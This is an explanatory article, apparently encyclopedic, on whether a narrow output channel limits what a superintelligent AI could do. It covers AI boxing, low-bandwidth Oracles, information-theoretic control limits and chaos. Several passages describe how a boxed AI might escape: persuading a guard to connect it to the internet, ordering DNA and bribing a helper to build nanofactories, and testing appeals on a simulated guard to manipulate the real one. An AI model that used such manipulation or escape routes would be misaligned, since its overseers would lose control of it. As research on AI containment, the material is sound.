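# Whether the world limits how much any intelligence can achieve through a narrow channel

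## What it means for the world to limit influence through a narrow channel

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect the world only through the connections that people give it. Some systems run machinery or trade on exchanges, while others only display a few words on a screen. Researchers who study the risks of systems far more capable than any human have long considered confining such a system to a screen like this, which they call boxing. Whether boxing could work depends in part on how much any mind, however intelligent, can achieve when very little can pass from it to the outside. Information theory, the physics of unpredictable systems and the psychology of persuasion all bear on the answer, and informed people disagree very widely about it.

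In one extreme story about what an AI could achieve through a narrow channel, an AI in a box says something to one person that leads them to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, ending with nanofactories, machines that build things at the scale of molecules, which have the power to kill everyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues against this story. Heninger and Johnson had heard it but had not found it in writing. They object that no mind could know when it spoke where its sentence would lead, because some event in the chain will depend on chaos, in the technical sense of dynamics in which small differences grow exponentially, so that prediction fails after a limited time.

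Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a mind with high enough cognitive powers could gain overwhelming capabilities through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". In his main example, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude nanofactory, which builds better ones.

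Both stories end with nanofactories, but they give the AI different means of getting there. The AI in the first says its sentence and then does nothing more, while Yudkowsky's system can read replies, correct an order that went wrong and look for a more willing helper. It can also use companies whose business is turning text into molecules. So the objection from chaos could be entirely right about the tone of voice and leave the DNA scenario largely intact. AI Impacts concedes something close to this, remarking that most people's views on AI risk do not depend on the story. The real disagreement is over narrow channels, which Yudkowsky discusses elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*. He judges that merely producing outputs for humans to look at would probably be enough for a much smarter system to escape, because human operators "are not secure systems".

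### The basic terms

A channel is a route by which one thing can affect another. For example, a hotel guest behind a closed door can signal to people outside by hanging a "do not disturb" sign on the handle or leaving it off. A narrow channel here means one that carries little information and is the only route by which a system can affect the outside world.

The unit of information is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as a coin toss. Because *n* bits distinguish at most 2^*n* messages, twenty yes-or-no questions can in principle pick out one object among 1,048,576. A message of ten words from a vocabulary of a thousand carries at most about 100 bits, and there are 10^30 such messages, most of them nonsense. A sentence is a narrow channel compared with an internet connection, but its sender can still choose among a great many messages.

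The receiver is the person or machine at the far end of the channel that gets the message and decides what to do with it. A pharmacist who doubts the dose on a prescription and phones the doctor is a receiver doing the job well. An actuator turns a message into physical or digital change, as a boiler does when the thermostat switches it on. Feedback means choosing each action after observing the effects of earlier ones, as people do when they adjust a shower tap while feeling the water. Setting the tap from another room is acting open-loop. The tone-of-voice story is open-loop throughout. The difference matters a good deal for chaotic systems. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, even though it is chaotic, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

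Leverage is how much a system changes outcomes for each bit it sends. A ceiling is a limit on leverage that no increase in intelligence can raise while the channel and the surroundings stay fixed. If a boxed system persuades its guard to connect it to the internet, the persuasion counts as leverage through the narrow channel, but the old ceiling no longer applies once the system is connected, because its channel is now wider.

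### What a single yes can do

"How much a system changes outcomes" can mean at least three things. Suppose a company's directors ask a system whether to accept a merger, allow it to answer only yes or no, and follow its answer.

We might count the outcomes the system can choose between. There are two, which is one bit, and a more intelligent system would have the same two.

Or we might ask how much uncertainty the answer removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for *N* equally likely possibilities comes to log₂ *N* bits. Say that the merger contract fixes everything that follows, so that a yes leads to one definite future, while a no leaves the company facing 1,024 equally likely futures. To an observer who thinks the two answers equally likely, the entropy beforehand is

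1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits,

where the 1 stands for the answer itself and the 10 for the 1,024 futures behind a no. If the system says yes, the entropy drops to zero, and a one-bit word has removed six bits of uncertainty. If it says no, the entropy rises to ten. The average over both answers is five, one bit less than at the start. This average reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the future, that is, how many bits knowing one thing tells you about another, and it can never exceed the one bit sent. Someone who says that a bit can remove only a bit of uncertainty is therefore right about the average and wrong about the particular answer that a system with a preference would give.

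The value of what changes is also separate from the number of bits. If the companies are two corner shops, the yes moves a few thousand pounds. If they are two banks whose joint failure would bring down others, it may cost millions of people their savings, though the bit counts are the same. If the system instead chooses the merged company's name from a list of 1,024, it sends ten bits and settles ten bits of uncertainty, but hardly anybody is better or worse off.

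*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an older essay, also separates uncertainty from value. It proposes to measure how well a process steers by ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The measure is log₂ of one over that fraction, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts for about 20 bits. Yudkowsky then imagines a single switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position removes only one bit of uncertainty. The only physical requirement is that one bit of entropy go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. A limit in bits therefore limits harm only if someone has also limited what those bits decide.

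### Whether a ceiling exists, where it is and whom it protects

People who argue about the limits of intelligence often treat three questions as one: whether there is a limit at all, whether it is near human performance, and whether it is low enough to prevent serious harm. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

The least controversial claim is that ceilings exist. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists limits that would bind any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy it takes to erase information, and the fact that experiments on weather, organisms or societies run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. People usually want to know how much headroom there is, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*,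 Heninger and Johnson's (2023) introduction to their work on chaos, objected that one can deny omniscience to any future AI and still believe there is ample headroom. The commenter gave the example of an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together, each at a hundred times human speed. It would be nowhere near omniscient, but no human organisation could keep up with it.

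Three games show how headroom varies. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost every child learns to force a draw and people are already at the ceiling. Chess has plenty, and machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997. AI Impacts gives pinball as an example of a task with little headroom, because after a few bounces nobody can predict where the ball will go or plan far ahead. A machine might still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board, so skill at the whole game may have a higher ceiling than planning a shot does.

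The harm a system could do does not depend simply on how far it can surpass humans. Chess programs are far better than any human and endanger nobody. Telephone fraudsters empty bank accounts with ordinary human powers of persuasion, so a system that stayed at the human level could also do serious damage, particularly if it could make many calls at once. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a longtime adviser because of evidence the AI supplies. The essay expresses doubt that the AI could therefore convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to. Even with that limit, its influence could be dangerous if the person who drops the adviser runs a government.

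### Four reasons to expect little from each bit

Some sceptics put the limit in the receiver. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that receivers must on average benefit from communication, since otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. People therefore check both the message and the messenger, which Mercier calls open vigilance, and mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much. (The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.)

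Chaos would be an obstacle even if every receiver were trusting. Heninger and Johnson observe that detailed weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, and that uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which no measurement can eliminate, can grow until it affects large-scale motion. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, and so harder to manipulate.

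*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) addresses weak actuators. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, distinguishes intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system can execute with its permissions, tools and physical access. Without any means to act or communicate, a system with perfect intelligence and knowledge would have a negligible effect on the world.

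The argument from diminishing returns takes its form from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggests that intelligence is also limited at some point by something else: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of the system in question, human cooperation, or physical law. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, still thinks intelligence is valuable and expects AI to transform medicine within years. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more bluntly that returns diminish because there is a limited supply of reliable information from which to predict anything.

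These arguments overlap, since chaos is on Amodei's list and a shortage of actuators could be another item on it. They also differ in strength, because diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling. An ability that improves by one step with every doubling of intelligence has steeply diminishing returns but no upper limit.

### The reply that the limit may be far above us

The general answer to all four is that a limit can be real and still lie far above anything people do. Yudkowsky grants that there are upper bounds on how much a mind can learn from evidence. One is that a bit of information the mind could not already predict can eliminate at most half the probability it spreads over its hypotheses. But at that rate twenty bits could reduce a million equally likely hypotheses to one, and no human investigator gets anywhere near that. This bound applies to a mind's inputs, but one could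 likewise say of its outputs that the existence of a maximum does not show that people have approached it.

Genewein and colleagues take a similar position on intelligence in general. They write that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near the human level, at least when many systems work together. They also caution that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible, which should concern both sides.

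In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unbalanced game, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict. He lists these limits separately from those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, any of which might stop a given line of AI systems much earlier. A better design could get past limits of the second kind, so they are not ceilings in the sense defined above, however firmly they hold for current machines.

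The limit may also depend on how much time the system has. Amodei expects that constraints that are rigid in the short run will often give way in the long run. For example, researchers may find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build a larger particle accelerator to get data they lacked. Only physical laws are completely fixed. A system with a week and a fixed set of helpers may therefore face a limit that would not hold if it had ten years for its advice to change the laboratory, the tools and the helpers.

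## Passwords, factored keys and short answer lists: what counting bits can limit

The surest way to keep a channel narrow is to list in advance every answer that may pass through it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a system that works this way in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They use "Oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must pick its answer from a list it is given, which in the most extreme version contains only "yes" and "no".

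The design is meant to hold in the worst case, where the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape more than it wants anything else. The worst case also includes at least one possible message that would eventually lead to the Oracle's release if a person read it. The Oracle would send that message if it could write freely, but it cannot if it must choose from a list that omits it, however intelligent it is.

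A list that needs *n* bits has at most 2^*n* answers. This limit is useful mainly because people can read a short list in full. At one minute per answer, a single reader could check a five-bit list of 32 answers in about half an hour and a ten-bit list of 1,024 in 17 hours. A twenty-bit list would take two years without sleep, and a thirty-bit list about 2,000 years. For questions that need free-form answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody then has to read every possible answer, but a dangerous message could get through if the estimate is too high.

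The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how good or bad the listed options are. Picking one of 32 companies takes five bits, the same as picking which of 32 cities to bomb. One of the paper's examples is a list of companies on a stock exchange, with the implied question of whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are *N* companies and the Oracle's pick comes in at rank *r*, the reward is (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. With 32 companies, someone who picks at random has a 1 in 32 chance of finding the best one, and a perfect forecaster always finds it. Nobody can do better than that, because whoever writes the list limits the choice to the companies on it.

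The same five bits can do more when the answer affects the thing it describes. If investors hear the Oracle's pick and buy the shares, their buying may raise the price, so the Oracle could make a winner of a company that would otherwise have done badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against such questions and prefer ones that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not people hear the Oracle's reply.

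### What a controller gains by looking

An Oracle picks well from a list only if it knows something about the world. In their 2000 physics paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much such knowledge can help a controller reduce uncertainty.

Let *X* be the state of some system before the controller acts, *C* the action, and *X′* the state afterwards. The entropy of *X* is

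H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state *x* and the sum runs over all the states. The controller succeeds to the extent that H(X′) is smaller than H(X).

Write ΔH_open for the largest reduction in entropy that any open-loop controller, acting without information about *X*, could achieve from whatever distribution over states suits it best. A controller with feedback looks at *X* first, so that its action depends on what it sees. The mutual information between state and action is

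I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the old state that would remain, on average, for someone who knew only the action. If ΔH_closed is the reduction that the controller with feedback achieves, the theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

A controller that uses feedback can reduce a system's entropy by at most the largest reduction possible without feedback, plus the number of bits of information that the controller's action shares with the system's state.

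Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. The setup is like a lamp in a locked room, equally likely to be on or off, with a button outside that toggles it. If a person can't see the lamp, pressing the button leaves it equally likely to be on or off, so ΔH_open is zero. A person who can see it through a window can press the button only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off. This removes one bit of entropy and requires one bit of information. If the window is so dirty that the person misjudges the lamp one time in ten, they get about 0.53 bits of information and the entropy falls by the same amount, which is the limit.

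If the button is replaced with an "off" switch, pressing it removes the whole bit of uncertainty without anyone needing to look, so ΔH_open is one bit and the window adds nothing. The merger contract under which a yes settled everything that followed works the same way, because answering yes requires no knowledge of the companies.

To prove the theorem, Touchette and Lloyd treat the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy cannot change. A shorter argument needs no physics. Consider only the occasions on which the controller, having looked, takes one particular action *c*. On those occasions it behaves just like a blind controller that always takes *c*, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than ΔH_open. The same goes for each of its other actions, and therefore for the average over all of them:

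H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open.

The controller that looks does have one advantage, which is that each of its actions comes with a narrower range of starting states. The size of that advantage is H(X) − H(X|C), the mutual information. Adding it to both sides gives

H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

An observer who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as one who does, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), and the theorem follows.

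The theorem concerns what a controller has seen, but it also limits a controller whose actions are restricted by a narrow channel. An action chosen from 2^*n* possibilities can carry at most *n* bits of information about anything. An Oracle that can only answer yes or no therefore cannot reduce the world's entropy by more than ΔH_open plus one bit, even if it knows the state of the whole world. In a chaotic system, every available action may let uncertainty grow. The theorem implies that, to stop that growth, a controller must take in bits at least as fast as the dynamics create uncertainty. Engineers know a more general form of this requirement as the data-rate theorem.

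What the theorem limits is the total, and a single bit can be worth much more than one bit of entropy. Suppose that a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random and a player types in a guess. If the guess is right, the computer changes its string to 00000. Otherwise it keeps the string it had. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and fills in the rest with ones, with these results:

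| Digits seen | Entropy left (bits) | Reduction from the latest digit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The fifth digit removes 2.83 bits of entropy, though it contains only one bit. The first four are of little use until it arrives. Altogether the player has removed five bits, which is within the limit of six. That limit allows five bits for the digits and one for ΔH_open, because a blind player can remove a full bit if the string is equally likely to be 00000 or one other known string.

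### Giving the controller a goal

Low entropy is a poor measure of success. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability is not enough. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone wants to go out every day, carrying an umbrella if and only if it is raining. Staying at home every day makes the result perfectly predictable but doesn't achieve the goal. Since this blind policy already removes all the entropy, the theorem does not imply that a person who always goes out correctly equipped must have looked at the sky.

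A 2026 extension of the theorem deals with this problem by giving the agent a goal. It replaces entropy with the distance between the outcomes the agent wants and those it produces, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the goal is to succeed every time, this distance is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the chance of success in each state of the world. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella succeeds half the time in either weather and is therefore one bit away from the goal. No blind policy comes closer. According to the extended theorem, if the best blind agent is some number of bits away from a goal, an agent that reaches the goal exactly must share at least that many bits with the world. A person who is always correctly equipped must therefore have one bit of information about the weather. For agents that only come close to their goal, the inequality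 contains a correction term.

An agent's goal need not be a predictable outcome. A poker player with a fairly strong hand may want to raise, call and fold in certain proportions, because opponents can exploit anyone who always plays such a hand the same way. Such an agent would look incompetent if judged by entropy.

Some tasks can't be done reliably through a narrow channel. Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely combinations and allows one attempt. A burglar with no information has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening it, which is ten bits short of certainty. Opening it every time therefore requires ten bits of information about the combination, and a five-bit channel can't carry that much, even if the sender knows the combination. The sender has only 32 possible messages, so the burglar can open the safe for at most 32 of the 1,024 combinations.

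### A password that guards a million bits

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how much optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. Optimisation here means the number of bits of a randomly chosen goal that a system can get through to the outcome. A system that can make a register hold any string of a thousand binary digits it wants performs a thousand bits. The natural guess was that observing *n* bits lets a system perform at most *n* more bits of optimisation than it could have done blind. The lamp fits this guess, since a person who sees it can make it match any wish for on or off, which is one bit, and a person who doesn't see it has no control.

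Passwords are an exception. Suppose a channel accepts a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password, and delivers the message if the guess is right but only a zero otherwise. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2^50, or about a thousand million million, of guessing it, and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password conveys the full million bits, so each of the 50 observed bits adds about 20,000 bits of optimisation.

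Observing a single bit can greatly increase how much a sender gets through a channel. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the channel accepts only even or only odd *n*-bit numbers. A sender who sees the result can get *n* − 1 bits through every time, because only the last digit is fixed. Without seeing it, the sender loses half of the messages and averages about *n*/2 bits. For a million-bit number, seeing the coin therefore adds nearly half a million bits on average.

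This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which measures control by how much it reduces entropy, or uncertainty about the outcome. By that measure a blind sender has excellent control, because its password will almost certainly be wrong and a wrong password always produces a zero. But the sender can't choose the result, and Wentworth asked about the ability to choose.

Suppose instead that a wrong guess leaves a million random binary digits in place at the far end. A sender with the fifty-bit password can replace them all with zeros, removing a million bits of entropy, while a blind sender will almost certainly remove none. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller could achieve from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind controller that always types that password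 clears the million digits. The limit for this lock is therefore a million bits plus fifty, which is correct but of no use to the lock's owner. The theorem does not guarantee that each observed bit adds at most one bit of control from a given starting distribution.

The password leaves a different limit in place, one that matters more for a boxed system. In any given situation, a sender who can transmit only *n* bits can choose among at most 2^*n* outcomes, whatever the lock and however much the sender has observed. The informed sender transmits a million and fifty bits to determine a million bits of the outcome, slightly less than one for each bit sent. A system with a 50-bit channel could type the password but would then have no bits left for a message. To make use of the open lock, it would need somebody else to act, or a second and wider channel.

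### Where the leverage came from

The password may seem to produce something from nothing. The blogger dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, set out to disprove the example but ended up accepting it with conditions. The post treats a whole world as one string of *N* bits, which fixed laws rearrange step by step. Like the microscopic laws of physics, these laws are reversible, so information never disappears. An agent in this world knows some of the bits, can set others, and wants a target region to contain certain bits.

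The simplest lock in such a world compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It takes three operations and uses up two "fuel" bits, which begin in a known state and end up effectively random. To know how the lock works, the agent must know which three bits each operation acts on, which makes nine addresses. In a world of 1,024 bits, each address takes ten bits. The agent therefore needs 90 bits of knowledge about a lock that delivers one bit to the target, and on this way of counting it always knows more than it controls.

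Regular laws can be described in far fewer bits. In a world of four million bits, an address takes 22 bits. If a lock swaps a million pairs of bits and each operation needs four addresses, a complete list of the operations takes 88 million bits. But if the pairs lie next to one another, an instruction to repeat the same operation a million times takes only about 108 bits. Real laws of nature are the same everywhere, and dr s argues that this is why people get so much leverage from comparatively little knowledge of them. Ignorance of the laws reduces this leverage. If the agent does not know a fraction *u* of the operations, each unknown one may spoil a bit its plan relies on, and after *t* operations the share of its bits that are still reliable has shrunk to about e^(−*ut*/*N*).

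A commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* argues that a button that opens or closes many doors at once can send the world down only two paths, so whoever presses it makes a one-bit choice. Whoever built the button did the hard work of narrowing all possible futures to those two. Another commenter imagines a thief who steals the account of the top player in an online game. The login might take 40 bits and give access to resources worth a thousand bits of influence over the game, but a thief who knew nothing about the game could do little with it. In reply, dr s agrees that such background knowledge counts, but adds that the thief does not need to know the game's source code. On this view, knowledge can yield more bits of control than it contains, as long as the world is already set up to allow it.

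The reply's accounting is sound, but it offers little protection to people who own locks. A bank spends years building a system in which a few digits can move a large sum of money, and a thief who has the digits can use that system. A boxed system could likewise use arrangements people have already made, such as a chain of command in which a general's short order moves an army. Some locks exist without anyone having built them. The Haber process turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. Naming a catalyst that makes it run takes only a few bits, though dr s leaves open how often lock-like laws would arise by themselves.

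### A message of 448 bits that needs no trust

RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, dates from 1977. Each user's public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key, so the method is secure only if finding them is hard. Researchers have tested that assumption since 1991 on a series of challenge numbers. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), factoring an 829-bit challenge number took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single computer core, which the team spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months.

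On 19 September 2026, Weis factored a larger challenge number, of 896 bits or 270 decimal digits, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors. The work used idle graphics processors and set the second record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

Each factor of RSA-896 has 135 decimal digits, or about 448 bits, and fits in one text message. Forty-five words from a vocabulary of a thousand can carry the same amount. A receiver needs only one factor, because dividing the public number by it gives the other. Checking the pair by hand would take 18,225 single-digit multiplications, but a computer does it immediately. A reader can still check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

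The sender's identity doesn't matter for such a message, because the receiver can check the factor by multiplying. A correct factor from a known liar works as well as one from a friend. The open vigilance that Mercier attributes to people is no obstacle here, because even the most suspicious receiver will end up accepting a correct factor. Receivers who must judge claims they cannot check may reject true ones.

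The 896-bit number is public and has only one pair of prime factors, so anyone who knows it already has enough information to determine them. Given the number, the factor has zero bits of entropy, but the message gives the receiver the result of a computation they lacked the resources to do. Entropy and mutual information do not measure the computation needed to reach an answer, so they cannot limit what a sender achieves by thinking harder or faster than the receiver.

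Bit counts also don't measure the value of what a key protects. RSA-896 was a research puzzle, and nobody lost anything when Weis solved it. A factor of a key in active use could let whoever holds it read private messages or forge signatures. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the resources needed to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. A factor of a 2,048-bit key would be about 1,024 bits long, a little over twice the length of the one Weis found, and would still fit into a few text messages. The only difficulty is finding it. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, so nobody can say how much a more capable system could improve on current methods.

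For very short messages of this checkable kind, the bit count does limit how much an Oracle can help. Suppose the Oracle can give only one of 32 listed hints on how to factor a number. The receiver could have tried all 32 in turn and stopped when one produced the factors, so the Oracle's choice cannot reduce the work by more than a factor of 32, however intelligent the Oracle is. If the receiver would need at least 2,700 core-years alone, a five-bit hint cannot bring the job below about 84 core-years, and a yes or no cannot bring it below 1,350. For a 448-bit message, the same argument allows a reduction by a factor of 2^448, which in practice is no limit. The argument also requires a receiver who can recognise a right answer, because trying every hint is useless without a way to tell which one worked. Even a 32-fold reduction may be decisive for someone who has 84 core-years of computing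 available but not 2,700.

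## Pinball: how chaos shortens plans

Someone who sends a factor of a public key has to get the arithmetic right but doesn't have to predict anything. Most plans also require the sender to predict the message's effects. Heninger worked through a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts to show how soon chaos makes such predictions fail.

The table is flat and frictionless. Three round disks of radius *R* stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap *L* between each pair. The ball travels in straight lines and loses no energy when it bounces. The player wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible but can't touch it after the launch, so the game is open-loop.

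Imagine two launches that differ very slightly, so that the balls approach the first disk on parallel paths a small distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. For a nearly head-on collision the difference is an angle of *d*/*R*. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

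(2*L*/*R*) × *d*.

A glancing collision separates the two balls even more. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the factor 2*L*/*R* is 5, so any uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 m, after 12 bounces it is 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball were heading for the centre of the next disk, the other would miss that disk. Heninger argues that nobody can launch a ball more precisely than to within an atom's width, and so no intelligence can plan a shot more than 12 bounces ahead.

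Better aim helps surprisingly little. Because the uncertainty grows exponentially, reducing it at the start brings only logarithmic returns, as Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. For this table the returns are as follows:

| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

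Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, but each thousandfold gain adds only 4.3 bounces. A thousandfold gain is about ten bits of precision, so each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits. A player who could nudge the ball on its way would have to take in at least 2.3 new bits per bounce to stop the uncertainty from growing.

The figure of 12 is uncertain. AI Impacts bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which implies that the more exactly someone fixes an object's position, the less exactly they can fix its velocity. But the principle restricts heavy objects much less. An 80-gram ball rolling at one metre per second could in theory start with an uncertainty of only about 10^−17 m, ten million times smaller than an atom. Heat makes the atoms in the ball and the disks jiggle by far more than that, so an atom's width may still be a reasonable limit on precision. Even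 ten million times the precision would add only ten bounces, raising the maximum from 12 to about 22.

So the growth of uncertainty limits how far ahead any player can plan in this game. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a player can plan three bounces. The best possible launcher is a million times more accurate, but it only allows about four times as many.

### From pinballs to people

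Heninger and Johnson draw two conclusions about AI from calculations like this one. One is that the tone-of-voice story fails because nobody could plan such a long series of accidents. They are right about that, but a long chain of events doesn't have to consist of accidents. If the remark persuades somebody to want the same result as the AI, that person will correct for whatever goes wrong. Someone who has agreed to post a letter will walk round a closed road and come back the next day if the post office is shut, and the sender doesn't need to foresee either obstacle. Chaos therefore rules out plans in which each event must set off the next without correction, but it is a much weaker objection to plans that recruit people with goals of their own.

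The other conclusion is that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI fear. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, and when they do, small differences typically grow large in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. This would thwart an AI that planned to test thousands of sentences on a simulated guard and then say the most effective one to the real guard. It would also make it harder to find a strange image or phrase that triggers one precise response. The AI might have to rely, as people do, on rules of thumb and imagining itself in the other person's place. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that the limit on manipulation is fairly low.

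The weak step in this argument is from neurons to choices. The molecules of air in a room collide chaotically, but the pressure on the window hardly changes, because it depends on the average of a vast number of collisions. Much of what people do is similarly steady. A bank clerk who hears "seven times eight" will think of 56 each time, although the neurons never fire in exactly the same pattern twice. Whether a guard opens a door to someone shouting "fire" probably depends more on training and beliefs, which last for years, than on what a particular neuron does in the next second.

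AI Impacts concedes that some human behaviour is clearly predictable and offers three explanations. The relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time. If they are, the chaos may still have stable statistics, as air does. And people who predict others by empathy use a brain much like the one they are predicting. But Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system can also change in ways nobody can foresee. A guard's chance of agreeing to a request may depend on a mood nobody could have predicted the day before.

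Even so, a manipulator can do a lot with probabilities. Suppose chaos prevents a simulation from predicting whether the guard will give in today, but a thousand runs show that one appeal works 30 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. Choosing the first appeal makes the manipulator six times as likely to succeed as choosing the second. In a conversation, the manipulator can also watch how the guard reacts and adjust.

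A calculation about neurons cannot show how high such probabilities can go, because that is a question about people. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how well the most skilled humans can brainwash one another, but say they have not done so. They describe their page as a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions.

### Whether the argument proves too much

In the pinball essay, Heninger explains why some people are so good at pinball even though it is unpredictable. Professionals score mostly from the parts of the table where the ball's path is predictable, and they avoid the rest. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. Some ramps release extra balls after a few successful shots, and Heninger guesses that designers added this feature to bring the chaos back.

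AI Impacts takes this style of play as confirmation that chaos limits what players can do. Critics of the argument conclude instead that a limit on prediction need not limit results. Twelve bounces is the limit for a plan that sends the ball among the disks, but a good player looks for a plan that avoids them. The critics have the stronger argument, at least where a predictable route to the goal exists. Without such a route, the limit on prediction also limits open-loop plans.

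A more general reply is that the argument applies equally to humans, who have nevertheless landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox. In its simplest form, the argument is that plans can reach only a limited distance because they depend on predictions, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable. To conclude that an AI could do little better than people, one would also have to assume that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown this, and it would imply that human science has little left to discover, which few people on either side believe.

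Heninger and Johnson don't claim that much. They point out that many important systems have too many variables for anyone to prove when they are chaotic. Engineers can often design chaos out, as when they put a vehicle on rails, and small corrections can sometimes steer a chaotic system. Chaos can also be too slow to affect any plan people make. The Earth's mantle may churn chaotically, but AI Impacts thinks uncertainty about it is unlikely to grow appreciably in less than 100,000 years. Heninger and Johnson also don't expect humans helped by narrower AI systems to match a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

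The remaining claim is that some predictions have a low limit on how accurate they can be. Each prediction has its own limit, so we have to work out separately where it is and how close people have come to it. Weather forecasting is a good test case because researchers have studied its limit for sixty years and keep careful records of how accurate their forecasts are.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

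*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea of a roughly two-week limit on weather forecasts to 1966, when Charney and colleagues reported that small errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks.

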